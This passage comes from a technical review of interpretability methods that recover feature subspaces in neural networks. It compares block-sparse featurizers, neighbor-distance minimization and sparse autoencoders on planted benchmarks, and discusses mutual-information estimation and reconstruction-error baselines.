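Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) repeated the experiment with nearly the same setup in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They used 64 segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, with four of these features in each activation. They tested only the Grassmannian BSF, with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active. They describe this as an ideal setting for the method, since there are as many active blocks as features present and every feature fits into one block.

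To give the SAE a better chance, they also grouped its latents into candidate subspaces after training, using two methods based on statistics of when and how strongly the latents fire. In a second dataset, certain features tended to occur together.

| Method | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent features | Jerpelea and Ananthram, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
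| SAE, latents grouped by ValuePCA | – | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | – | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping removed much of the SAE's disadvantage when the features were independent. It worked less well with correlated features, probably because latents for two different features that often occur together look like latents for the same feature. The correlations did not affect the BSF's average.

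It is unclear why the BSF did so much worse than in Fel and colleagues' test. Fel and colleagues reported each method at the best settings from a sweep, which may explain part of the gap. But Jerpelea and Ananthram also varied the number of blocks and the number of active blocks, and neither change solved the problem. Training details could also matter. One high score on a planted test is not enough to establish how well a method works, even on similar data.

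The main error was splitting. Many features ended up in two blocks, each reproducing part of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialize in the feature at about the same time, and for a while their subspaces overlapped about twice as much as random ones. The subspaces then moved apart until they were nearly orthogonal. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns from the activations on which it fires, which reinforces whatever the other block misses, but they say they do not fully understand the process.

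Splits of this kind would be hard to detect in a real network. Duplicate blocks would have overlapping subspaces, but two halves of one feature can look like two separate features. The two blocks fired together more often than chance, but not often enough to clearly indicate a split, because the limit on active blocks favors using one block per feature.

Features were split across blocks even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Increasing the number of active blocks from four to six or eight made recovery worse, and at eight, every feature was spread over several blocks. This is a serious problem for real activations, because nobody knows how many features are present at once. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 64 active blocks for the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, and also found that most of the features they examined were split among several blocks.

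Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a new selection rule, *Tournament Top-K*. For each activation, the rule goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one already selected. If two blocks later overlap strongly, the one that has won more of these contests permanently excludes the other. On the correlated dataset, the share of well-recovered features rose from 0.77 to 0.90. However, they designed the rule and its thresholds by watching known splits in the same synthetic data, so it might not do as well on activations with different geometry.

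The other error was merging. Every block had three dimensions, so one block sometimes held as many as three line segments. This barely lowers the R² score. When one of the three segments is present, each of the other two is also present only 3/127 ≈ 2.4% of the time, so merging adds an error of only about 0.05 to each segment's score. As with recall, every feature can score well even if the features are not in separate subspaces.

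Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to prevent merging by giving the BSF a mixture of 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. They tested four ways of selecting blocks, and all failed. With ordinary selection, the larger blocks were selected too often because their norms are larger on average. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's dimension favored the one-dimensional blocks instead. As with NDM, the correct solution had a lower loss than the one training reached. Once a feature had settled into a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

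### Networks trained on data with known factors

These tests don't show whether networks that learn from sequences, as language models do, arrange their activations this way. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small transformers trained to predict the next token. The tokens came from five hidden random processes. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations was a single token, so nothing in the training data indicated that a token had five parts.

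To predict well, the network needs to track each process's state, which it can only infer from the tokens so far. Each state has three components that sum to a constant, so it varies in two dimensions. Tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations. The second arrangement would have needed 135, so the network represented the processes separately. Versions with enough room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

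To locate each process's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied that process's symbols while holding the other four fixed, and found the main directions in which the activations changed. The five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately, and the combined data needed 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly orthogonal, so the subspaces overlapped slightly. The overlap fell sharply during training, but only for the first two directions of each process, as expected if each process has its own plane.

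The arrangement persisted when the processes were not fully independent. In one experiment, each process depended on the ones before it in a chain, and the network still represented them separately. In another, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens at random. An observer cannot tell which tokens were replaced, so the best estimates for the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still began by compressing their activations to about ten dimensions at every noise level. With more noise, the activations later expanded into additional dimensions.

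This is good evidence that training can produce nearly orthogonal subspaces, even when the data does not quite justify them. But all five processes affect every token, and Huang and Hahn also found strong orthogonality in that situation. Many properties of real text are rare. If a weekday and a chemical element were each relevant to 1% of tokens, independently, both would be relevant to only 0.01%, so training would put little pressure on the model to keep their subspaces orthogonal.

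Shai and colleagues also needed to know the five processes to find the subspaces, and they say finding them without supervision will require new tools. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* made some progress on this with a pipeline that clusters SAE latents. In a small transformer trained on five similar processes, the pipeline recovered all five without using their labels and found the right dimension for each. The match was far from exact, with a mean R² of 0.61 on held-out data.

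*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment closer to real language. A hidden variable with eight states controlled how a language model was steered while it wrote a corpus, and a second model learned from that text. A linear regression could read the probabilities of the eight states from the second model's residual stream, although they were noisier than an ideal observer's. The more natural data made the ground truth less clean, because a control model could also guess the current state better than chance. Ordinary text had already exposed it to the kinds of variation used for steering. The regression was also fitted to the known answer, so the experiment did not test whether a method could find the subspace without it.

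### Large synthetic benchmarks

The planted tests above have at most a few hundred features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test for ordinary SAEs, with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form trees, for example with "golden retriever" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of a given parent can be active at a time. Some features are also correlated, and some are far more common than others.

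The benchmark scores individual directions, so it does not directly test subspace recovery, but its results are relevant because clustering methods start from SAE latents. Each latent served as a detector for the planted feature it matched best and was scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to identify the features, and the SAEs failed to extract all of it.

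Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the benchmark is realistic because it reproduces several patterns from SAEs trained on language models. For example, one SAE design scores well on feature quality despite poor reconstruction, both on the benchmark and in language models. This agreement suggests that the benchmark is useful for comparing SAE designs. It is weaker evidence about correct recovery in language models, because the feature-quality scores there are proxies. They acknowledge that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the depth of the trees to match a real model, and they leave multi-dimensional features to future work.

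### From planted success to real success

Researchers usually present a planted test before applying a method to a real network. The implied argument is roughly this:

1. The method recovers planted subspaces from activations alone.
2. Real activations have the same kind of structure as the planted ones.
3. The method runs as well on real activations as it did in the test.
4. The subspaces it finds in a real network are therefore probably correct.

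The evidence for the first claim is fairly good but uneven. NDM succeeded completely on two small networks and almost completely on two larger ones. BSFs performed much better in one study than in another with almost the same data.

It is much harder to establish that planted activations resemble real ones, because designers usually plant the structure that their method assumes. Huang and Hahn planted mutually exclusive features in independent groups, trained networks in which those groups occupied orthogonal subspaces, and then looked for orthogonal subspaces. Fel and colleagues derived the BSF from the assumption that activations are sums of a few points in low-dimensional subspaces, and generated their data in the same way. They state that this is a hypothesis about real activations. Such tests are a reasonable way to check that a method works as intended, but they are not evidence that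 real activations fit its assumption, because the planted data were built to fit it.

Each method has passed a test that the other would probably fail. The subspaces in Fel and colleagues' data have at least 64 + 64 × 2 = 192 dimensions in total, but the space has only 128, so they can't all be orthogonal and no NDM partition could match them. If a BSF with two six-dimensional blocks, both always active, were applied to Huang and Hahn's 12-dimensional network, any division of the space into two orthogonal halves would reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the training loss would not favor the planted division. Real activations may not resemble either dataset.

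Modest changes to the planted data can alter a result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of SAE recovered nearly all the planted directions in one version of the data, while three other types recovered almost none. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared a popular proxy for SAE quality with true recovery on several variants of the large benchmark. The correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, although some of that variation was noise from single runs. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore cautions that applying a synthetic result to a trained network requires checking how the network's features are distributed and represented, which is unknown.

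Shai and colleagues provide the best independent support for the resemblance, because they did not plant orthogonal subspaces in the activations. Their work makes Huang and Hahn's assumption more plausible for variables that matter on every token. There is less support for assuming that rare features also have orthogonal subspaces, or that every feature fits into a subspace of two or three dimensions.

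The third claim, that the method runs equally well on real activations, is doubtful for NDM. Huang and Hahn used a different version of the algorithm in the toy tests. It started with much smaller subspaces than in GPT-2 Small, searched for neighbors among far fewer activations, and used the restart trick. Optimization also got harder at 32 and 64 dimensions, and GPT-2 Small has 768. For BSFs, the main difference is that researchers don't know how many features are active in real activations. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that doubling the setting for this number was enough to split every feature.

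Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions are true is unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument is persuasive when the planted data satisfies the method's assumptions, as it did when BSFs split features in Jerpelea and Ananthram's test. MFA's low score shows only that MFA cannot represent sums of features, not that real activations are such sums. Researchers can also diagnose a failure by comparing the loss of the answer a method found with the loss of the correct answer, which is known only in a planted model. They need a better optimizer if the correct answer has a lower loss, and a different objective if it has a higher one.

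Passing a test rules out some basic problems, such as an objective that scores the wrong subspaces better than the right ones even under ideal conditions, but it does not rule out false positives. NDM and BSFs return subspaces for any activations, and none of the tests described above for these two methods included data with no feature groups. Such data would show how convincing the output can look when there are no groups to find.

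*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* makes a comparison of this kind in a real model, Gemma-2-9B, by running the same pipeline on real clusters of latents and on random clusters of the same sizes. Thirteen real clusters and three random ones passed the first geometric screening. In a second test, the position within the cluster's shape had to predict the next token better than any single latent did. Five of the thirteen real clusters passed, and none of the random ones did. Without ground truth, this cannot confirm that the five are correct, but it shows that the geometric screening alone would have let some meaningless clusters through.

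## Statistical independence between subspaces

Low statistical dependence between subspaces is a natural proxy for correct recovery in GPT-2, which has no known planted features to compare a partition with. If two feature groups are independent, as Huang and Hahn's definition requires, the subspaces that hold them should be independent too, and researchers can estimate this from the activations alone. However, NDM optimizes roughly this same quantity, so the
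 proxy is a weaker check on NDM than on other methods.

### Mutual information and total correlation

The entropy H(X) of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is. If X has n equally likely values, H(X) is log₂ n bits. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Total correlation extends the definition to any number of subspaces:

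C(X₁, …, X_S) = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

Suppose activations have two dimensions, each encoding a separate yes-or-no property, so that the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally likely. Each coordinate has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A rotation by 45 degrees moves the points to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). Each coordinate is now 0 with probability 1/2, √2 with probability 1/4 and −√2 with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The pair still has four equally likely values, so the mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. The covariance is zero in both cases, so correlation can't distinguish them.

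For a round Gaussian cloud, the mutual information between perpendicular axes is 0 bits at every angle, so a perfect score doesn't show which axes are correct. The uniqueness theorem excludes this case.

After the rotation, the four points also look like a single feature group with four mutually exclusive features, two at opposite ends of each axis. So the activations alone can't show whether the network stores two independent properties or one property with four values. Minimizing dependence always gives two independent properties. If the four features varied in strength, the points would form a solid cross, and no rotation would make its coordinates independent.

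### From neighbor distance to total correlation

Huang and Hahn argue that NDM lowers total correlation. The argument has four steps:

1. Rotating the whole activation space moves the points without stretching anything, so the joint entropy H(X₁, …, X_S) stays the same.
2. Total correlation therefore falls exactly when the sum of the subspaces' own entropies falls. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) derives the same result for single directions.
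3. Points drawn from a concentrated distribution lie close together, so distances between neighbors can be used to estimate entropy.
4. Shorter neighbor distances within the subspaces mean lower entropies, and therefore lower total correlation.

For step 3, *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) gives a formula for N points in d dimensions:

Ĥ = (d/N) Σ log εᵢ + constant,

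where εᵢ is twice the distance from point i to its neighbor.

Step 4 has a gap, because NDM adds up the distances instead of their logarithms and leaves out the factor d. Suppose two subspaces have the same dimension, and neighbors are 10 apart in the first and 1 apart in the second. A rotation changes these distances to 9 and 1.5. NDM's loss falls from 11 to 10.5, but the sum of the natural logarithms rises from 2.30 to 2.60, so the subspaces have become more dependent by the entropy formula.

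The plain sum gives the most weight to subspaces whose points are far apart. This could matter in practice, because variance differed by up to a factor of 16 between the 32-dimensional subspaces of one GPT-2 partition.

Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári (2010) show in *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* that a sum of plain distances can be used to estimate Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes ordinary entropy as order 1. In d dimensions, the sum grows in proportion to e^(H/d), where H is the Rényi entropy of order 1 − 1/d. The order is 0.5 for the two-dimensional subspaces at the start of NDM's toy tests and 0.97 for the 32-dimensional ones in GPT-2. Because 0.97 is close to 1, the uneven weighting is a larger concern in GPT-2 than the type of entropy.

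Whether an entropy criterion recovers independent sources can depend on the type of entropy. Pham, Vrins and Verleysen (2008), in *On the Risk of Using Rényi's Entropy for Blind Source Separation*, proved that for every order of Rényi entropy except 0 and 1, the criterion fails to recover some independent sources. Their proof concerns single directions, so it does not show that NDM fails, but the guarantees for Shannon entropy can't be assumed to hold for NDM's loss.

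Huang and Hahn tried restoring the logarithm, but it did not help. One possible reason is that each group in their toy networks is inactive on a quarter of the inputs. In a correct subspace, all those inputs map to the same point, so their neighbor distances are zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. The entropy formula assumes that points are spread smoothly, which is not true of points on a few lines.

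A correct objective could still lead to the wrong rotation. If the four points are rotated by 20 degrees instead of 45, each coordinate has four different values and an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 2 bits, which is higher than at either the correct axes or the 45-degree axes. With a little noise added to the points, a gradient method that started near 45 degrees would therefore settle there instead of at the correct axes. Vrins, Pham and Verleysen (2007) proved in *Mixing and Non-Mixing Local Minima of the Entropy Contrast* that entropy has false minima of this kind when the sources' values cluster around a few well-separated points. Many properties of text are discrete, so this may partly explain why NDM's rotation sometimes gets stuck.

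### The merging rule

NDM uses mutual information directly only to decide which subspaces to merge. It relies on the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. *Improving Numerical Stability of Normalized Mutual Information Estimator on High Dimensions* (2024) describes how it works:

1. For each activation, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor in the two subspaces taken together.
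2. In each subspace separately, count the activations within that distance. Call the counts n_X and n_Y.
3. Average over all N activations to get Î = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(n_X + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)⟩.

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose N = 10,000, k = 4, and X and Y are independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most activations that are close in X are far apart in Y, so the search has to reach further, and both counts are about 200. The estimate is then about ln 10,000 + ln 4 − 2 ln 200 = 0. If Y is a copy of X, the counts drop to about 4 and the estimate rises to about 8 nats. That is the highest possible value with this N and k, although the true mutual information between two identical continuous variables is infinite.

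Huang and Hahn first rescale each subspace to the same total variance, which reduces the estimation error without changing the true mutual information. They then divide the estimate by the subspaces' combined dimension, a rough stand-in for their entropy. With a threshold of 0.04, two 32-dimensional subspaces merge if their estimated mutual information exceeds 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats, while two 128-dimensional ones need more than 10.24 nats. The estimator's ceiling is below 10.24 nats with fewer than about 15,000 activations, so the larger pair could not merge on that little data even if one subspace were an exact copy of the other.

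A higher threshold leaves more subspaces unmerged. The table shows the range over four layers of GPT-2 Small, with the largest pool of candidate neighbors. The merging interval is the number of training steps between rounds of merging.

| Merging threshold | Subspaces, interval of 4,000 steps | Subspaces, interval of 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5–6 | 9 |
| 0.03 | 7–10 | 9–10 |
| 0.04 | 10–13 | 11–13 |
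| 0.05 | 10–16 | 12–15 |

Every layer probably ended up with exactly nine subspaces because of the training schedule. With the longer interval, merging could not begin until after step 20,000, and training ended by step 100,000, which left time for ten rounds. Each round merges at most an eighth of the subspaces, so ten full rounds reduce 24 subspaces to nine. Merging would probably have continued if training had run longer.

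Huang and Hahn tried several thresholds and, finding that no single value worked best for all three models, settled on 0.04 for GPT-2 Small, 0.02 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.01 for Gemma-2-2B.

The rule also compares subspaces only in pairs. Suppose three subspaces hold one bit each, and the third bit is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Every pair has zero mutual information, but the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. NDM would leave the three separate at any positive threshold. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes that pairwise dependence is sometimes not enough to recover the subspaces, although algorithms based on it often work well.

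### Values on planted data

In two of the toy networks, Huang and Hahn measured NDM's loss partway through training, when some subspaces still mixed feature groups, and again once every subspace was pure. At both points, they searched for neighbors in pools of 4 and of 1,024 activations.

| Toy network | Pool size | Loss while mixed | Loss once pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 20 features | 4 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
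| Two groups of 20 features | 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features | 4 | 0.340 | 0.322 |
| Groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

The loss fell in every case, but by only 5 to 8% with the small pool, compared with 64 to 75% with the large one. In the first network, if an activation in a pool of four has an active feature, there is about a one in nine chance that any of the other three shares it. Its nearest neighbor therefore usually lies on another feature's line, even in a pure subspace. In a pool of 1,024, about 38 other activations share the feature.

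The loss is useful only for comparing partitions of the same activations with the same pool size. Its value also depends on the scale of the activations and the dimensions of the subspaces, so a low loss in GPT-2 does not by itself indicate a correct partition.

Mutual information separated the planted groups much more clearly. In the four-group network, any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have selected the correct pairs, including the 0.04 that Huang and Hahn used. In GPT-2, small changes to the threshold between 0.02 and 0.05 often change the number of subspaces. This suggests that the values are spread out, with no obvious gap between related and unrelated pairs. The groups in GPT-2 may be less distinct than the planted ones, or NDM may not have separated them well.

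### Values in language models

Huang and Hahn compared the trained NDM partitions with blocks of the network's original coordinates that had the same dimensions, in four layers of GPT-2 Small and one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. In all three models, the estimated mutual information between subspaces was considerably lower with NDM. They present the values as heat maps and give no overall figure for the reduction.

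The comparison shows that the learned rotation changed the dependence between subspaces, but it is not a fully independent test because Huang and Hahn used the same estimator for merging, which removes the pairs with the highest normalized values. They also chose the dimensions to suit the NDM rotation rather than the original coordinates.

Minimizing mutual information directly worked less well. In one attempt, a neural network was trained to tell whether two pieces came from the same activation, and the rotation was trained to make this difficult, but the KSG estimate did not fall significantly. In another, neural networks were trained to predict each piece from the other. This reduced the dependence more, but it remained well above the level reached by a variant of NDM that repeatedly splits the space in two. Huang and Hahn suspect that the problem may be the optimization rather than the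 objective. Neighbor distance therefore has a practical advantage, despite the gap in its derivation.

Unusually, cutting the original coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B into blocks gave many nearly independent subspaces. But when Huang and Hahn intervened on these blocks, interventions that affected the model's use of memorized facts tended to also affect its use of facts from the prompt. Intervening on some of the NDM subspaces affected only one of the two. Low mutual information is therefore not enough to show that a partition separates the mechanisms a network uses.

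### Whether to divide a subspace further

Low dependence between subspaces cannot show that one of them should be divided, since even a partition with only one subspace has a total correlation of zero.

Engels and colleagues therefore look for dependence inside a subspace. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information that any rotation can achieve between two parts a and b of a feature f:

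S(f) = min I(a; b)

If S is close to zero, the feature splits into nearly independent parts. Their mixture index measures how many of the points fit into a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here v sets the direction of the band, c its position, and ε (usually 0.1) its relative width. A high M suggests that one part of the feature is often inactive while another is active. A feature is a good candidate for being irreducible if S is high and M is low.

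The four points from the earlier example have S = 0 because the original axes are independent, and M = 0.5 because a band can cover two of the four points. For points spread evenly around a circle, S is above zero, and M is about 0.22 because a band along the edge of the circle covers about 22% of the points.

Engels and colleagues computed both indices in two dimensions. For S, they estimated the mutual information on a 40-by-40 grid at each of 1,000 rotation angles. For M, they searched for the best band by gradient descent. They applied the tests to 1,000 clusters of SAE latents from GPT-2, averaging each index over up to four planes per cluster. When they ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M), the weekday circle came 9th, the month circle 28th and the year circle 15th.

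These ranks are far better than chance, but they depend on how the indices are combined. Under another ranking rule, the months ranked 105th. Engels and colleagues also could not tell whether other high-scoring clusters were real features that they had failed to interpret. There is no clear cutoff. In their synthetic tests, they judged a feature with M = 0.18 unlikely to be a mixture and a feature with M = 0.26 likely to be a mixture. A perfect circle scores between the two. They acknowledge that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

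The mixture index is a poor check on NDM. If three equally common features lie on three lines in a plane, NDM should keep them together as a group, but a band along one line contains at least a third of the points. The separability index fits NDM's goal better, but it is hard to compute for larger subspaces because the number of angles needed to describe a rotation grows from one in two dimensions to 496 in 32. The splitting variant of NDM avoids an exhaustive search by training a rotation for each possible division and keeping the one with the lowest mutual information. In preliminary tests, it was slower than merging and no more accurate.

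### Correlated and rare variables

Independence can also favor the wrong axes when the true variables are correlated. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no properties of a city as ±1 along perpendicular directions and uses them to answer different questions. For each property, both values are equally common, and the two properties agree for 90% of cities, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits. After a 45-degree rotation, the new coordinates are proportional to the sum and difference of the properties. The only information these coordinates share is whether the properties agree, so their mutual information is 0.47 bits. The rotated axes therefore score as more independent, although the network uses the original ones. The same happens whenever the properties agree for more than about 89% of cities.

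Huang and Hahn decided not to test whether NDM separates attributes such as a city's country and continent, because these have high mutual information. They doubt that a network would naturally store such attributes in separate subspaces, and say that NDM might merge them even if the network did. However, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers that kept some dependent variables in separate subspaces, so we can't assume that correlated variables share one.

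Rare features cause a different problem because mutual information is averaged over all inputs. Suppose a weekday is relevant to 1% of tokens, and a partition wrongly splits its representation across two 32-dimensional subspaces, either of which is enough to identify the day. If the subspaces have nothing else in common, they share 0.08 bits about whether a weekday is present, plus 1% of log₂ 7, or 0.03 bits, about which day it is. The total of 0.11 bits is about 0.075 nats, or 0.001 after dividing by their combined dimension of 64. This is far below any threshold that Huang and Hahn tried, so NDM would not merge the two halves, and the partition would look almost perfectly independent.

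Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on interventions, which depends on whether a network's computation can be split without changing its answers. This definition would address both problems, but they did not adopt it as their main one because it needs a specific set of prompts, so it can't be used to search for features without supervision.

### Estimating mutual information in many dimensions

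All the values for language models depend on the KSG estimator, which becomes unreliable in high dimensions. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that its bias is of order N^(−1/(d_X + d_Y)), where N is the number of samples and d_X and d_Y are the dimensions of the two variables. For two 32-dimensional subspaces, the exponent is −1/64, so halving this term would take 2⁶⁴ times as many activations. The bias may be smaller if the activations vary mainly along a few directions.

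The same paper notes that in the published comparisons with known values, the serious errors were all underestimates. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates in a test of independence, because they make subspaces look less dependent than they are. They also make NDM merge subspaces too rarely, which leaves true subspaces split.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested KSG on 500-dimensional data generated from ten underlying dimensions, with a true mutual information of 4 bits. KSG did not approach the correct value, even when the results were extrapolated to unlimited data, but neural estimators came close. KSG can therefore be inaccurate even when the underlying dimension is low.

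Strong dependence is especially hard to measure. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that any estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information. If a frequently active feature has been split in two, the halves may share a lot of information, so the estimate could be far too low in the cases where merging matters most.

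These errors matter less when comparing two partitions with the same dimensions and number of activations, as Huang and Hahn did with NDM and the original coordinates. The part of the bias that depends only on dimension and sample size would affect both equally, but the bias also depends on how the points are distributed, which the rotation changes. The direction of the difference between the two partitions is therefore more credible than its size.

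## Reconstruction error and description length

Mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Reconstruction error is much easier to measure, because it only requires rebuilding each activation from the recovered units and comparing the result with the original. Researchers usually report it as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing h̄ every time scores 0.

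### Why a low error is not enough

Explained variance is always 1 for an orthogonal partition. For example, the original axes split the activation (3, 4) into (3, 0) and (0, 4), and axes rotated by 45 degrees split it into (3.5, 3.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to (3, 4). The same holds for every rotation in any number of dimensions, so reconstruction error can't be used to tell whether NDM has found the right partition.

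A BSF can fail to reconstruct an activation because only k of its blocks are active. But larger blocks make reconstruction easier whatever the true subspaces are, since every two-dimensional block lies inside a three-dimensional block that fits at least as well. Fel and colleagues trained 288 BSFs on DINOv3, a vision model with 768-dimensional activations. Explained variance rose with the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the block size. In the largest settings, 384 coordinates were active at once, and a fixed random subspace of that size captures half the variance on average. Fel and colleagues concluded that reconstruction error could not rank the methods.

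A good reconstruction also doesn't show how a method has stored a concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) points out that an SAE can reconstruct a concept well whether it keeps the concept in a few latents or spreads it over many. Blocks don't remove this ambiguity. Chang and Krutsylo trained BSFs in several ways, using labels for the objects in each image, and had a language model judge whether the image regions that activated a block most strongly shared a specific meaning. Blocks with the same architecture scored 93% on average with their own training method and 68% with a simpler one.

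### Explained variance and planted features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much explained variance and recovery can differ when each feature is a single direction. The synthetic data had 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Every SAE had the correct number of latents and average number of active latents. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

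When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Each feature contributed equally to the variance, so the 3 recovered features accounted for about 0.1% of it. The rest of the reconstruction came from latents that matched no feature.

A large dictionary can explain much of an activation even when its directions are random, because it offers so many combinations. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given activation. That direction explains about 12% of the activation, and 20 well-chosen directions explain much more.

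In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about 0.0003%. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK design recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. The designs mostly recovered common features. The most common 8% of features contribute about 55% of the variance here, so missing the rare ones lowers explained variance only slightly.

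The study found a similar gap on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's large benchmark, where features are correlated. Three SAEs had similar explained variances, between 0.889 and 0.897. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best latent was 0.49 and 0.50 for two of them, but 0.64 for the third, a TopK SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every activation, while the other designs let the number vary. The study suggests that this stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions. BSFs with a fixed k have the same kind of limit and may benefit from it.

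### Random baselines in a language model

The same study tested how much of an SAE's score depends on learned directions by training SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at or near random values. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. The "frozen decoder" baseline keeps every latent's direction random and trains only the encoder. The "frozen encoder" baseline keeps the encoder weights random, and these largely determine when each latent fires. The "soft-frozen decoder" baseline lets each direction change but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

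The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures how well an intervention on the latents changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
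| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An SAE with entirely random directions explains 57% of the variance, so 57% is a more sensible reference point than zero. Explained variance still separated trained SAEs from the baselines better than the other measures did. Across two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, but in only 21 for concept detection and 20 for causal editing.

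The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it seems, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence against these measures. According to the study, the chance that a given feature direction lies within reach of any latent is about 10⁻³¹⁶. But a latent can detect a feature without pointing exactly at it. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6 and still meet the soft-frozen limit of 0.8 similarity with its starting point, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so soft-frozen latents may have learned a lot. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows the same latent a similarity of at most 0.31 with the feature, explained variance fell to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68.

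The study also tested whether latents are meaningful as groups rather than individually. With the best five latents per concept, trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3 to 8%. This is weak evidence about subspaces, because a classifier can read a concept from five latents even if they don't span the right subspace. The study did not test block methods, but a similar baseline would be easy to build for the Vanilla BSF by fixing random blocks in the decoder and training only the encoder.

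### A recovery theorem for block methods

Reconstruction error is more informative when the training objective also charges for complexity. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that, under certain conditions, minimizing such an objective recovers a feature's subspace exactly. The method resembles a BSF, but its objective has an extra term:

average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ ‖D_k E_k‖*

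E_k and D_k are the encoder and decoder of block k, so D_k E_k is the linear map from an activation to the block's output. The nuclear norm ‖·‖* adds up the map's singular values, so a block pays for every dimension it uses. The theorem assumes that:

1. Every activation contains the same single feature, without noise.
2. The feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace (a circle if d = 2).
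3. Each block has at least d dimensions, and one block is active at a time.
4. The penalty λ is above 0 and below t²/d.
5. Training reaches the lowest possible value of the objective.

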